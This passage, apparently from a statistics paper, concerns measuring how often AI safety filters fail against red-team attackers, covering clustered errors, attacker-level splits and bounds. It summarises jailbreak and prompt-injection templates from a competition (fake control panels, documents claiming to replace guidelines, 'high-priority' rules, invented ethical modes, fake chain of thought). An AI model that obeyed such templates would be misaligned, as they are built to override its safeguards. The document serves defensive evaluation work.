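A red-team developer is in a better position, because the log records which filter each attempt faced. If the developer estimates one κ from all attackers against all filters, real differences between the filters will count as overdispersion, so the estimate of κ will be too low and the reported rate too high. Comparing attackers only with others who faced the same filter avoids this. The same problem remains if the pool mixes groups that the log doesn't record, such as professionals and beginners.

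### No known way to thin the beta-binomial

Most red-team logs record the number of attempts, so a thinning method for the beta-binomial would be more useful than one for the negative binomial. A search found no such method. The methods in Neufeld and colleagues' paper on convolution-closed distributions don't apply, because the sum of two independent beta-binomial counts isn't generally beta-binomial.

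Suppose two attackers each make two attempts, and each is equally likely to get 0, 1 or 2 successes, independently of the other. Each attacker's count is then beta-binomial with α = β = 1, and their total is 0 with probability 1/9, or 11.1%. The beta-binomial for four attempts with the same mean and variance gives 10.6%, so the total is not exactly beta-binomial.

Dharamshi and colleagues found ways to thin some distributions that are not closed under addition. One is the beta distribution with one parameter known, where the original value is the geometric mean of the parts. But a success count must be thinned into parts that add up to the total, which is impossible for an attacker with two attempts.

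If two independent parts add up to 0, 1 or 2, then apart from a constant shift each part must be 0 or 1. Let their probabilities of being 1 be s and t. The total is 0 with probability (1 − s)(1 − t), 2 with probability st, and 1 with probability s(1 − t) + t(1 − s). The square of a sum of two positive numbers is at least four times their product, so

P(1)² ≥ 4 P(0) P(2)

For the beta-binomial with n = 2, P(1)² − 4 P(0) P(2) equals −4ρp(1 − p), which is negative whenever ρ is above zero, so no pair of independent parts can produce such a total. This argument doesn't cover larger n, where a method might exist for particular values of α and β, but it would have to work when p is unknown.

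Negative binomial thinning is a reasonable substitute when successes are rare, as in the running example, because the two models then give similar counts. It works poorly at high success rates, for the same reason that Poisson thinning works poorly on binomial counts with a 50% success rate.

### A competition in which 50 people did most of the work

Dziemian and colleagues' competition ran for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. Its 41 scenarios included 18 with tool-using agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with computer-use agents. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action without revealing it in its reply. The organisers asked vendors to turn off any safety filters, so the success rates are for the models alone.

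The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successful attacks. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. Since the two shares are about equal, the top 50 as a group succeeded at about the average rate. Their influence on the results therefore seems to have come mainly from the number of attempts they made, although Dziemian and colleagues write that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence.

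Concentration therefore shows how much a small ρ can weaken the estimate, but it doesn't by itself show that ρ is large. The ρ for this competition would depend on how much success rates differed between individuals, including within the top 50.

For the scenarios with tool use, the organisers report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow corresponds to about 90,000 independent attempts. The table shows how the interval would widen for two assumed values of ρ. These figures are only illustrative, because they also depend on an assumption about how the attempts were divided among the participants.

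| Assumed ρ | All 464 participants equally active | 50 participants make 88% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68% to 4.96% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| 0.01 | 4.58% to 5.06% | 4.28% to 5.36% |
| 0.05 | 4.36% to 5.28% | 3.64% to 6.00% |

A ρ of 0.01 is a modest assumption, meaning that attackers' success rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 4.8%. With the concentrated pattern, the design effect would be about 15, so the 90,000 attempts would be about as informative as 6,000 independent ones and the interval would be nearly four times as wide. If a developer randomly split these attempts in half, the numbers of successes in the two halves would have a correlation of about 0.87.

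The earlier competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people, an average of about 900 each. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect would be about 10 if everyone had made the same number of attempts, and larger if they hadn't.

### Four templates from four people

Dziemian and colleagues also searched the successful attacks for near-copies that worked in several scenarios and on several models. They converted each attack's text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked attacks whose numbers were very similar, and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios. Five groups remained:

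| Template | Successful attacks | Scenarios | Models | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the guidelines | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Formatted "high-priority" rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented ethical modes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless content followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Each of the first four templates came entirely from one participant, and together they account for 98 successful attacks. A filter that recognises the fake control panel would probably block most of the 63 attacks that use it, while other filters would probably let most of them through. If a developer splits the log by attempt, about 31 of the 63 will go to the selection set and 32 to the test set. The filter that recognises the template will do better on the selection set, and it will do better again on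 the test set because the attacks there are nearly the same. That advantage is real against this template but is weak evidence of how well the filter will block the next participant's ideas.

Templates also cause successes to come in bursts. Successful attacks on most models accumulated fairly steadily, but the counts for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely.

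### Ranking 27 strategies

Of the organisers' 27 attack strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The exceptions were redefining words and multilingual text, at 1.9% each, and emotional manipulation, at 1.6%.

The top two strategies had success rates too close to tell apart, but the log seems sufficient to distinguish strategies whose rates differ more. Fake chain of thought succeeded in 4.3% of 13,878 entries, while hiding the attack in legitimate content succeeded in 3.4% of 103,305. If the entries were independent, this 0.9-point difference would be about five standard errors. A design effect of about 6.4 would reduce the difference to the usual threshold for significance. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect would be that large if the 13,878 entries came from about 25 equally active people, which is plausible in a competition where 50 people made most of the attempts.

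Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, that a participant may have made many attempts with a single strategy, which would bias the ranking. They left the data unchanged because they weren't sure how to remove the repeats. A strategy's success rate also depends on who used it. If a few strong attackers favored fake chain of thought, it would rank high even if it worked no better for them than other strategies.

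Splitting the entries at random wouldn't expose the error, because the same people's attempts would appear in both halves. A strategy that ranked first because of its users would probably rank near the top in both, and this agreement would seem to confirm the ranking.

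## A rate against these attackers or against new ones

In the running example with ρ = 0.05, an attempt-level split leaves a correlation of about 0.57 between the numbers of successes in the selection and test sets, across repetitions in which the developer recruits 40 new attackers each time. If the same 40 people made 2,000 new attempts in every repetition, with the same personal success rates, the correlation would be zero. The validity of an attempt-level split therefore depends on whether the reported failure rate should describe these 40 attackers or new ones.

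### Where the correlation comes from

Consider one attacker with personal success rate P, who has m attempts in the selection set and n − m in the test set. The covariance between the attacker's two counts has two parts:

Cov(S, T) = E[Cov(S, T | P)] + Cov(E[S | P], E[T | P])

The first part is zero because the attempts are independent once P is fixed, so the whole covariance, m(n − m)Var(P), comes from differences between attackers.

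Hivert and colleagues derive the same result for data that mix several groups. If the two parts are independent within each group, their overall covariance equals the variance between the groups. This is desirable in the gene-expression problem, because real differences between cell types should show up in both parts.

The same reasoning supports an attempt-level split if the report is about the 40 people who took part. Each person's success rate against a given filter is then a fixed number, and the test set's attack success rate is an unbiased estimate of the average of these rates, p̄, for whichever filter the developer chose. The estimate's standard error is about 0.67 percentage points, slightly below the 0.69 for independent attempts with a common success rate, so the ordinary upper bound holds.

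The split fails if the reported rate is meant to describe the pool the attackers came from. With ρ = 0.05, the average failure rate across 40 attackers typically differs from the pool's 5% by about 0.77 percentage points. Both sets share this error, so comparing them can't reveal it.

### The decision behind each rate

A rate against the people who took part is the right one when the same people will attack again. For example, a developer whose team of 40 contractors tests every release may want to know which filter holds up best against that team. Or a company may have an internal tool with only 40 users, all of whom joined the exercise. This rate also requires no assumption about recruitment, which helps because nobody draws red-teamers at random from a list of future misusers.

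A decision to release a system to the public needs a rate against new attackers, because almost everyone who attacks it later will have taken no part in the test. The usual approach is to treat the sample as drawn from a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. For attackers, the random draw is an assumption that can't be checked from the log. Still, users and regulators want to know how the system will hold up against new attackers, which a rate restricted to 40 named people doesn't measure.

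Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) prove in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out part has the same relation to the rest of the data as future cases will have. An ordinary random split is therefore unbiased if future cases come from the same clusters, and they complain that researchers often avoid it because they wrongly believe it is never valid for correlated data. If future cases come from new clusters, an ordinary split makes prediction look easier than it will be. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between a known entity, whose random effect recurs in the test data, and an unseen entity, which has a new one.

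Measuring ρ doesn't settle which target to use. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that this depends on how the sample relates to the population, particularly whether the population contains clusters missing from the sample. In one of the paper's simulations, a random 1% sample from a population of 100 clusters included people from every cluster, and a treatment's effect varied strongly between clusters. Over 10,000 samples, ordinary 95% intervals for the average effect were accurate, while intervals adjusted for clustering were much too wide.

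Some pools are of intermediate size. Suppose that 80 people have access to a tool, and that a random 40 of them attack it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies a survey-sampling formula for such cases to language model benchmarks. For t attackers out of a pool of size K, with v test attempts each, a simplified version is

Var = (1 − t/K) × Var(P)/t + E[P(1 − P)]/(tv)

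The first term is the uncertainty from which people in the pool took part, so it is zero when all of them did. In the running example, an attempt-level split leaves 25 test attempts per attacker. For a filter fixed in advance, the standard error is 0.67 points if the pool is just the 40 attackers, 0.86 points if it has 80 people, and 1.02 points if it is unlimited.

### General skill and filter-specific skill

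Whether an attempt-level split biases the rate for new attackers depends on what makes attackers differ. An attacker may be good at getting past every filter, for example by writing harmful requests in innocuous language. Another may know one trick that a single filter misses. The personal success rate of attacker i against filter j is then

Pᵢⱼ = pⱼ + Gᵢ + Fᵢⱼ

where pⱼ is the filter's failure rate against the whole pool, Gᵢ is the attacker's general skill and Fᵢⱼ is the skill specific to that filter. Both average zero over the pool, and their variances add up to ρp(1 − p).

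If the developer replays one log through all ten filters, the attackers' general skill is noise that the filters share, so it doesn't bias the choice, but it does make the test rate a less certain estimate for new attackers. If each filter had its own attackers, general skill would bias the choice too, because a weak group would make its filter look good in both sets.

Filter-specific skill biases the choice because the developer tends to pick a filter that these 40 attackers happen to be bad at beating. They are equally bad at beating it in the test set, so its test failure rate is also too low.

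To derive the size of this bias, write Ḡ and F̄ⱼ for the averages of the two skills over the 40 attackers, and eⱼ and e′ⱼ for the luck of single attempts in the two sets. If all ten filters have the true rate p, their observed rates are

selection rate of filter j = p + Ḡ + F̄ⱼ + eⱼ

test rate of filter j = p + Ḡ + F̄ⱼ + e′ⱼ

The developer picks the filter with the lowest F̄ⱼ + eⱼ. With normally distributed errors that are independent between filters, the lowest of ten such sums averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, and the share of this shortfall that belongs to F̄ⱼ is Var(F̄)/(Var(F̄) + Var(e)). The average error of the reported rate is therefore

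−1.54 × Var(F̄) / √(Var(F̄) + Var(e))

If all of ρ = 0.05 is filter-specific, F̄ has a standard deviation of 0.77 points and e of 0.67 points. The formula gives −0.89 points, so the developer reports about 4.1% for a filter that fails 5% of the time. The table shows the result for other shares:

| Share of ρ that is filter-specific | Average reported rate, attempt-level split |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
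| 25% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 4.1% |

The 4.1% figure is correct for the first target. On average, the chosen filter fails about 4.1% of the time against these 40 people, because the developer chose it for doing well against them.

More attempts by the same people make the error larger. With ten times as many attempts, the developer more reliably picks the filter that works best against this team, and the average reported rate falls to about 3.9%. Four times as many attackers with 50 attempts each would halve the error.

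A developer can estimate general and filter-specific skill from a replayed log by randomly splitting each attacker's attempts into two equal halves and counting the successes in each. Across attackers, the covariance between first-half counts against one filter and second-half counts against a different filter comes only from general skill. When both counts are against the same filter, the covariance comes from general and filter-specific skill together. Subtracting the first covariance from the second, then dividing by the number of pairs of attempts across the halves, gives an estimate of the variance of filter-specific skill. With 40 attackers this estimate will be rough, though ten filters provide many pairs of filters to average over.

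There is some evidence that filters share weaknesses. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors from two vendors on several kinds of attack. All three let through hidden instructions that change how a model responds, such as telling it to answer in a cipher. Their miss rates also rose close to 100% when a program rewrote attacks as harmless-looking prose. An attacker who relied on either technique would have high general skill. But filters that share a blind spot may still differ on other attacks, so a developer who hasn't measured filter-specific skill shouldn't assume that it is zero.

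### Splitting by attacker

An attacker-level split avoids the bias by putting all of a person's attempts in the same set:

1. List the attackers. Merge accounts that belong to one person, and treat a team that shared its attacks as one attacker.
2. Fix this list before looking at any verdicts.
3. Draw half of the attackers at random for the selection set. All their attempts go with them.
4. Replay the selection set's attempts through every filter and choose the filter with the lowest rate.
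5. Replay the test set's attempts through the chosen filter and report that rate, with an interval that treats the attacker as the unit.

The test attackers did not affect which filter was chosen, and if they were drawn independently from the pool, their skills are unrelated to those of the selection attackers. The reported rate in the running example therefore averages 5%, regardless of how much of the attackers' skill is general and how much is specific to particular filters.

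Step 2 matters because a developer who groups attackers after seeing results can change the answer. *Unbiased Treatment Effect Estimation under Network Interference via Neighborhood-Excluded Cross-Fitting* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of cluster-level splitting, where each cluster goes whole to a random part. Under that definition, a separate coin toss assigns each cluster, so a set could get anywhere from about 14 to 26 of 40 attackers. Drawing exactly 20 for each set is better. If attackers differ greatly in activity, the developer can pair those with similar numbers of attempts and randomly assign one from each pair to each set.

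The split costs precision. The test set now has 20 attackers with 50 attempts each, and its standard error as an estimate for new attackers is

√(0.05 × 0.95 × 3.45 / 1,000) ≈ 1.28 percentage points

where 3.45 is the design effect. A developer who wrongly took the 1,000 attempts as independent would report 0.69 points. Most of the difference isn't due to the split, because an attempt-level test set, with 25 attempts from each of 40 people, already has a standard error of 1.02 points for new attackers. Keeping attackers whole raises it by another quarter.

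An attacker-level split also makes the choice of filter less reliable. If one filter fails 4% of the time and another 5%, and attackers' skill is entirely filter-specific, the developer picks the better filter about 76% of the time with an attempt-level split and 71% with an attacker-level split.

Some statisticians consider grouped splits unnecessary for cross-fitting, which trains auxiliary prediction models on one part of the data, applies them to another and then rotates the parts. In *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026) prove that splitting as if the observations were independent usually removes the bias that cross-fitting is meant to remove, even when observations are correlated. They accept that grouping is justified for estimating out-of-sample error. A failure rate against new attackers is an out-of-sample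 error, so their theorem doesn't support using an ungrouped split to estimate it.

### Standard errors that count attackers

The formula with the design effect needs a value for ρ. Cluster-robust standard errors avoid this by using the differences between attackers directly. For a test set of N attempts, in which attacker i has xᵢ successes in nᵢ attempts and the overall rate is p̂, the standard error is

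SE = (1/N) √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − nᵢp̂)² )

This is a compact form of the formula Miller recommends for benchmark questions that come in related groups. Miller's version starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of observations in the same cluster. The term is positive when both observations are above the average or both are below it. The two versions are practically identical.

Suppose 14 of the 20 test attackers have 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 successes, and the other six have none. That is 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, an average of 2.5 per attacker. The squared deviations from this average add up to 157, so the standard error is √157/1,000, or 1.25 percentage points. Multiplying by √(20/19), a correction for the number of attackers, gives 1.29. The 95% upper bound should use the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, whose critical value is 1.73, instead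 of the normal distribution's 1.645. The bound is then 5% + 1.73 × 1.29 points, or about 7.2%, compared with 6.3% if the attempts are treated as independent.

An alternative is the jackknife, which leaves out one attacker at a time and recalculates the rate. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the variance as (A − 1)/A times the sum of the squared changes, for A attackers. When everyone makes the same number of attempts, the standard error is the same 1.29 points. The individual changes also show how much the rate depends on one attacker. Without the most successful one, it falls from 5.0% to 4.2%.

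The developer can also resample whole attackers, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The developer draws 20 attackers with replacement from the 20 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the rate over all their attempts. After a few thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of the rates serves as an upper bound. In the example, the standard deviation of these rates is again about 1.25 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered intervals for language model evaluations.

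The effect of clustering on the standard error varies greatly. On results from Anthropic models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones on a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times on maths questions translated into several languages, and 1.10 times on another reading test. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled 57 whole subjects of a benchmark instead of single questions, and the standard error for the top rank rose by 3%. A developer can't know in advance how much clustering will matter for an attack log, but calculating both standard errors takes a few lines of code.

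Miller gives a paired version of the clustered formula for comparing two filters on the same attacks. It applies the formula to the difference between the two filters' scores on each attack. An attacker's general skill largely cancels out in these differences, so the comparison can be precise even if each filter's failure rate is very uncertain. The developer can use the paired version on the selection set to see whether the winner clearly beat the runner-up.

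### Too few attackers

All these methods use the attackers in the test set to estimate how much attackers differ. If the test set has few attackers, the estimate is poor and usually too small. In the example, the two most successful people produced 18 of the 50 successes, and a test set without them would have given a lower rate and a narrower interval. Resampling can't correct this, because it never draws an attacker better than the best one in the test set.

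Qiu measured how badly resampling can fail. One experiment drew 100 maths problems from templates, each of which generates many variants of one problem, and asked how often a 95% interval contained the model's score on the full set:

| Problems drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems taken as independent | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
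| 50 templates × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

A second experiment drew 40 programming tasks from a few software repositories. When whole repositories were resampled, the intervals had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. These tests used benchmark questions. Attackers' success counts are probably more skewed, so coverage with 20 attackers may be lower than it was with 20 templates.

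Unequal activity has the same effect as a small number of attackers. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the theory behind cluster-robust standard errors fails if one cluster makes up a fixed share of the sample, however large the sample is. Activity in the 2026 competition was so uneven that its pooled rate depended on the equivalent of at most about 64 equally active people. An attacker-level split would leave about half that number in each set. The jackknife seems to be the safest choice here. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested several methods on 50 clusters with sizes as unequal as the numbers of companies registered in each US state, and found the jackknife-based ones remarkably robust to unequal sizes.

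Rare successes also make resampling less reliable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 test items, each with 84 model outputs, to check whether an effect on harmful answers was significant. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.025, but the bootstrap gave 0.18 because some resamples contained almost no harmful answers, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result, which is debatable with so few items.

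The best remedy is more attackers. If that is impossible, the developer can use a value of ρ from earlier exercises and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ρ = 0.05 and 50 attempts per attacker, this makes the interval 1.86 times as wide. When Qiu did this with values of ρ from separate data, coverage on the concentrated designs rose to between 93% and 98%. The method worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu also warns that ρ is specific to each pair of model and benchmark. A ρ measured against last year's filter may therefore be wrong for a new one.

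### No successes among 20 attackers

If the chosen filter blocks all 1,000 attempts in the test set, the cluster-robust standard error is zero and every bootstrap resample gives a rate of 0%, so neither method gives a usable bound. The log also contains no information about ρ, since there are no successes to cluster.

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, but only if the attempts are independent. A bound that doesn't need this assumption uses one yes-or-no outcome per attacker. Let q be the share of attackers in the pool who would break through at least once in 50 attempts. If the 20 test attackers are independent draws, the chance that none of them breaks through is (1 − q)²⁰, and setting this to 0.05 gives

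q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

The test therefore does not rule out that one attacker in seven would get past the filter within 50 attempts. This bound holds no matter how strongly each person's attempts depend on each other.

The two bounds agree when attempts really are independent, because a failure rate of 0.3% per attempt gives an attacker a 14% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. They diverge when attackers differ. If one attacker in seven had a trick that always worked and the rest had none, the failure rate per attempt would also be about 14%, and 20 attackers would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing. Intermediate cases need a model. With beta-binomial attackers, the bound on the failure rate after 1,000 blocked attempts is:

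| ρ | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 14% |

A developer who has a credible ρ from earlier tests can use this table. Without one, the developer can defend only the 14% bound on attackers. That bound may be more relevant anyway, because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer.

More attempts by the same 20 people don't lower the 14% bound on the share of attackers who break through, but they extend the claim to attackers who try more times. Lowering the bound below 1% takes 299 attackers, none of whom succeed. If one of the 20 attackers breaks through, the bound rises to about 22%.

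### Attacks that several people share

Attackers aren't always independent. Nine participants in the 2026 competition used the same template, so even a split by attacker could put that template in both sets.

One solution is to link any two attackers who used the same template and put linked attackers in the same set. But a popular template can link most of the participants into a single group, which makes a split impossible. Another solution is to remove from the test set every attempt that uses a template found in the selection set. The reported rate then describes new attackers with new templates and leaves out the most widespread techniques.

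The better solution again depends on what future attackers will know. If a template was public before the exercise, new attackers will know it too, so it is realistic for it to appear in both sets. If one participant invented it and shared it with friends during the exercise, the friends' attacks are not independent evidence, and the developer should treat the group as one attacker.

Links between attempts can also be hard to see. Qiu at first separated the maths templates within each of three difficulty levels, so no template was in both parts of the data. But the three levels came from the same 100 original questions, and most of the questions in one part were also in the other at a different difficulty. When Qiu split the data by original question instead, the result for single tries hardly changed, but for success within 16 tries, the estimated ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28 and coverage with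 ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Qiu notes that the new split also left fewer distinct questions for estimating ρ, so the leak may not explain the whole change. A similar leak can occur in red-team logs when several attackers reword prompts from the same published list.

All the attackers attack the same scenarios, so splitting the data by attacker puts every scenario in both sets. The split therefore can't show how the chosen filter would do on a scenario outside the exercise. This is acceptable if the scenarios are the tasks the system will perform, but if they are only examples, the developer has to split the scenarios as well.

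Suppose each of the 40 attackers makes five attempts on each of ten scenarios. The developer puts 20 attackers and five scenarios in the selection set, and the other 20 attackers and five scenarios in the test set, so each set has 500 attempts. The remaining 1,000 attempts pair a selection attacker with a test scenario, or a test attacker with a selection scenario, so the developer can't use them in either set. *Inference in High-Dimensional Panel Models* (2025) uses the same rule for its two-way splits, so that the two parts of the data share no cluster in either dimension.

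The standard error must also allow for both groupings. MacKinnon and colleagues give the variance as

V = V(attacker) + V(scenario) − V(attacker and scenario)

where each term is a cluster-robust variance for that grouping, and the last one groups attempts that share both the attacker and the scenario. Without the subtraction, the formula would count those attempts twice. Using only the last term would be a serious mistake, because it treats one person's attempts on different scenarios as independent. The estimate can come out negative, and a third grouping, such as the template, brings the number of terms to seven.

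With five test scenarios, V(scenario) is estimated from only five numbers, so the interval will probably be too narrow for a claim about new scenarios. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked a similar weakness by redrawing the 14 subjects of a 12,032-question benchmark 1,000 times. In almost every redraw, five or six of the nine comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten were too close to call, so the overall conclusion was stable despite the small number of subjects.

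According to MacKinnon and colleagues, economists follow two rules of thumb when several groupings are possible. One is to use the coarsest grouping, which is risky when it leaves few clusters. The other is to use the grouping with the largest standard error, which is safer but can make intervals wider than necessary. For a red-team log, the developer can calculate the standard error with attacks grouped by attacker, then by template, then by scenario, and publish the largest along with the number of clusters in that grouping.

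## How much data to spend on choosing, and methods that reuse all of it

A developer with a valid way to split the data must still decide how much goes to each set. A larger selection set makes the developer more likely to pick a good filter, and a larger test set gives a tighter bound on that filter's failure rate. The calculations below treat attempts as independent. If outcomes cluster by attacker, both sets have a smaller effective sample size, and the developer should divide attackers, rather than attempts, between the sets.

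### What the split share controls

The selection set gets a share ε of the Fisher information about the failure rate, and the test set gets 1 − ε. The standard error of a rate is one over the square root of the information, so for the test rate it is

0.49/√(1 − ε) percentage points

in the running example. An even split multiplies the standard error by 1.41, and putting 90% of the data in the selection set multiplies it by 3.16.

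To see what the selection set gains, suppose that one of the ten filters has a true failure rate of 4% and the other nine have 5%. Each faces its own 2,000 attempts, and errors are normally distributed:

| Split share (ε) | Chance of choosing the 4% filter | Average true rate of the chosen filter | Average 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 40% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
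| 50% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 61% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 69% | 4.3% | 6.7% |

As the share of data used for choosing rises from 10% to 50%, the average upper bound hardly changes, while the chosen filter keeps getting better. An even split is therefore a reasonable default here. A developer who cares more about deploying a good filter than about publishing a low bound could use up to about 70% of the data for choosing.

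No single value of ε is best for every problem. Neufeld and colleagues varied ε in simulations where the task was to find the right number of clusters or underlying factors. Small values were enough when the structure was easy to see, but weak structure needed larger ones. Performance fell in every setting as ε approached 1, because too little data remained for testing.

They also compared thinning with sample splitting on a regression problem with 100 observations and 20 candidate variables, five of which had real effects. Both methods used one part of the data to select variables and the other to test them. Over 10,000 simulated datasets, the two methods gave nearly identical results at both ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.8. At ε = 0.8, which gave more of the data to selection, both methods found a real variable more often, but their intervals excluded zero less often.

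Thinning did better when there were 42 observations and one of them held most of the information. Thinning always divides the information in the chosen proportion, but sample splitting puts that observation in one set or the other. An unpredictable division also makes intervals wider on average. If the test set is equally likely to get 30% or 70% of the information, the average variance of its estimate is 2.38 times that of the full data, compared with 2 times for a guaranteed 50%. In a red-team log, very active attackers can cause the same problem in an attacker-level split, which is a reason to pair attackers with similar numbers of attempts before assigning them.

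### Rare failures

Splitting leaves fewer prompts for the final test, which is a problem when a developer hopes to report no successful attacks. A model that sometimes produces harmful output may produce none during the test and be falsely certified. Kaur's figure for keeping the chance of this below 5% is 299 prompts at a 1% harm rate, and at a 0.1% harm rate it takes 2,995.

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, meets the 1% standard easily. The chance that a model with a 1% harm rate passes all 520 is 0.5%. If the developer uses half of the prompts to choose a filter, the chance of passing the other 260 is

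0.99²⁶⁰ ≈ 7.3%

so the test no longer meets the standard. The upper bound after a clean test doubles, from 0.57% to 1.15%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, and StrongREJECT, with 313, also have enough prompts for the 1% standard if the developer uses all of them for testing, but not after an even split.

The developer can start from the claim they want to make, work out how many test prompts it requires, and use the rest for selection. If testing requires 299 prompts, AdvBench leaves at most 221 (42%) for selection. StrongREJECT leaves 14, which is too few to compare filters.

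Even 260 prompts are too few to choose reliably between filters that rarely fail. If one filter fails 0.5% of the time and another 1%, they will let through about 1.3 and 2.6 attacks on average. A developer who picks the filter with the lower count, and breaks ties at random, will pick the worse one about one time in four. Kaur similarly reports that detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, more than twelve times the number needed to certify one model at 1%.

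A developer can avoid this by choosing the filter on different data. The test rate is valid as long as the test data are independent of the choice, so the selection data don't have to represent future attacks. Attacks that have already worked against other models are useful for selection because they succeed often enough to separate the filters. The developer can then keep every representative attempt for the test set. However, the ranking on these attacks may differ from the ranking on representative ones, as it did in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The developer may then deploy a worse filter, though the reported rate would still be correct for that filter.

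### One split, fixed in advance

Two analysts who split the same log with different random seeds may choose different filters. With two equally good filters, independent counts and an even split, this happens a third of the time. *Inference conditional on selection* mentions this arbitrariness as a reason some scientists are uncomfortable with thinning. The reported rate is still valid for whichever filter the analyst chose.

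When one analyst tries several splits and publishes the most favourable, the selection tends to make both the reported failure rate and its upper bound too low, as with repeated thinning. For example, if a filter's true failure rate is 5% and the developer publishes the lowest upper bound from ten half-and-half splits, that bound will be below the true rate about a quarter of the time, instead of at most 5% of the time.

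Fixing the random seed before anyone sees a verdict prevents this only if the rest of the plan is fixed too, so the developer should publish ε, the unit of assignment (attempt or attacker) and the selection rule along with the seed. If the attacks have already been scored, the developer can take the seed from a source it doesn't control, such as a public lottery drawn on a date announced beforehand.

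### Averaging over several folds

Cross-validation splits the data into several equal parts, or folds. The developer uses each fold once as the test set, chooses a filter using the others, and averages the test rates. Neufeld and colleagues do this with thinned counts. With five folds, each training set has the same 80% of the information as a single split at ε = 0.8, but averaging makes the results less noisy. In their simulations, five-fold cross-validation found the right number of clusters or factors more often than a single split, except in one setting where the signal was already strong enough.

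Folds are useful for choosing a filter, but reporting a failure rate from them is harder to justify because the developer may choose different filters on different folds. The average failure rate then describes the developer's method of choosing, whereas users need to know the failure rate of one filter.

The average can also mislead when all the folds agree. If the same filter wins in every fold, the average of its test rates is simply its rate on the full data, which is the figure that suffers from the winner's curse. Consider two filters with a true failure rate of 5%, each facing its own 2,000 attempts, and two folds of 1,000:

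| Result | How often | Average reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both folds choose the same filter | 50% | 4.6% |
| The folds choose different filters | 50% | 5.4% |

Over all repetitions, the reported rate averages 5%, as it should. But it is too low when the folds agree, which is when a developer is likely to deploy with confidence. In those cases it is even lower than the 4.73% that the developer would report on average after using the full data both to choose a filter and to report its failure rate.

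The ordinary standard error doesn't give a valid confidence interval either. Each fold's test data help choose the filter in the other folds, so the test rates aren't independent. It is safer to use folds only within the selection set, to choose settings, and to report the failure rate from a separate test set.

### Bounds for all candidates at once

The developer can also use every attempt both to choose a filter and to report its failure rate, with a wider margin. The Bonferroni method gives each of k candidates an upper bound on its failure rate that has at most a 0.05/k chance of being too low. The chance that any of the k bounds is too low is then at most 5%, so the chosen filter's bound is valid however the developer chose it. The method requires the list of candidates to be fixed before the test. It allows any dependence between the candidates' failure counts, so the developer can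 replay the same log through every filter. Strong dependence does make the bounds higher than necessary.

For 2,000 attempts and a failure rate of 5%, the Bonferroni margin is the 1 − 0.05/k quantile of the normal distribution times 0.49 points. An even split has a margin of 1.645 × √2 × 0.49, or 1.13 points, for any number of candidates:

| Candidates | Bonferroni margin, all 2,000 attempts | Margin after an even split |
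|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 points | 1.13 points |
| 3 | 1.04 points | 1.13 points |
| 5 | 1.13 points | 1.13 points |
| 10 | 1.26 points | 1.13 points |
| 20 | 1.37 points | 1.13 points |
| 100 | 1.60 points | 1.13 points |

The two margins are almost exactly equal at five candidates. Bonferroni's margin is smaller with fewer candidates and larger with more. A split that puts 30% of the data in the selection set has a margin of 0.96 points, which matches Bonferroni's at two candidates.

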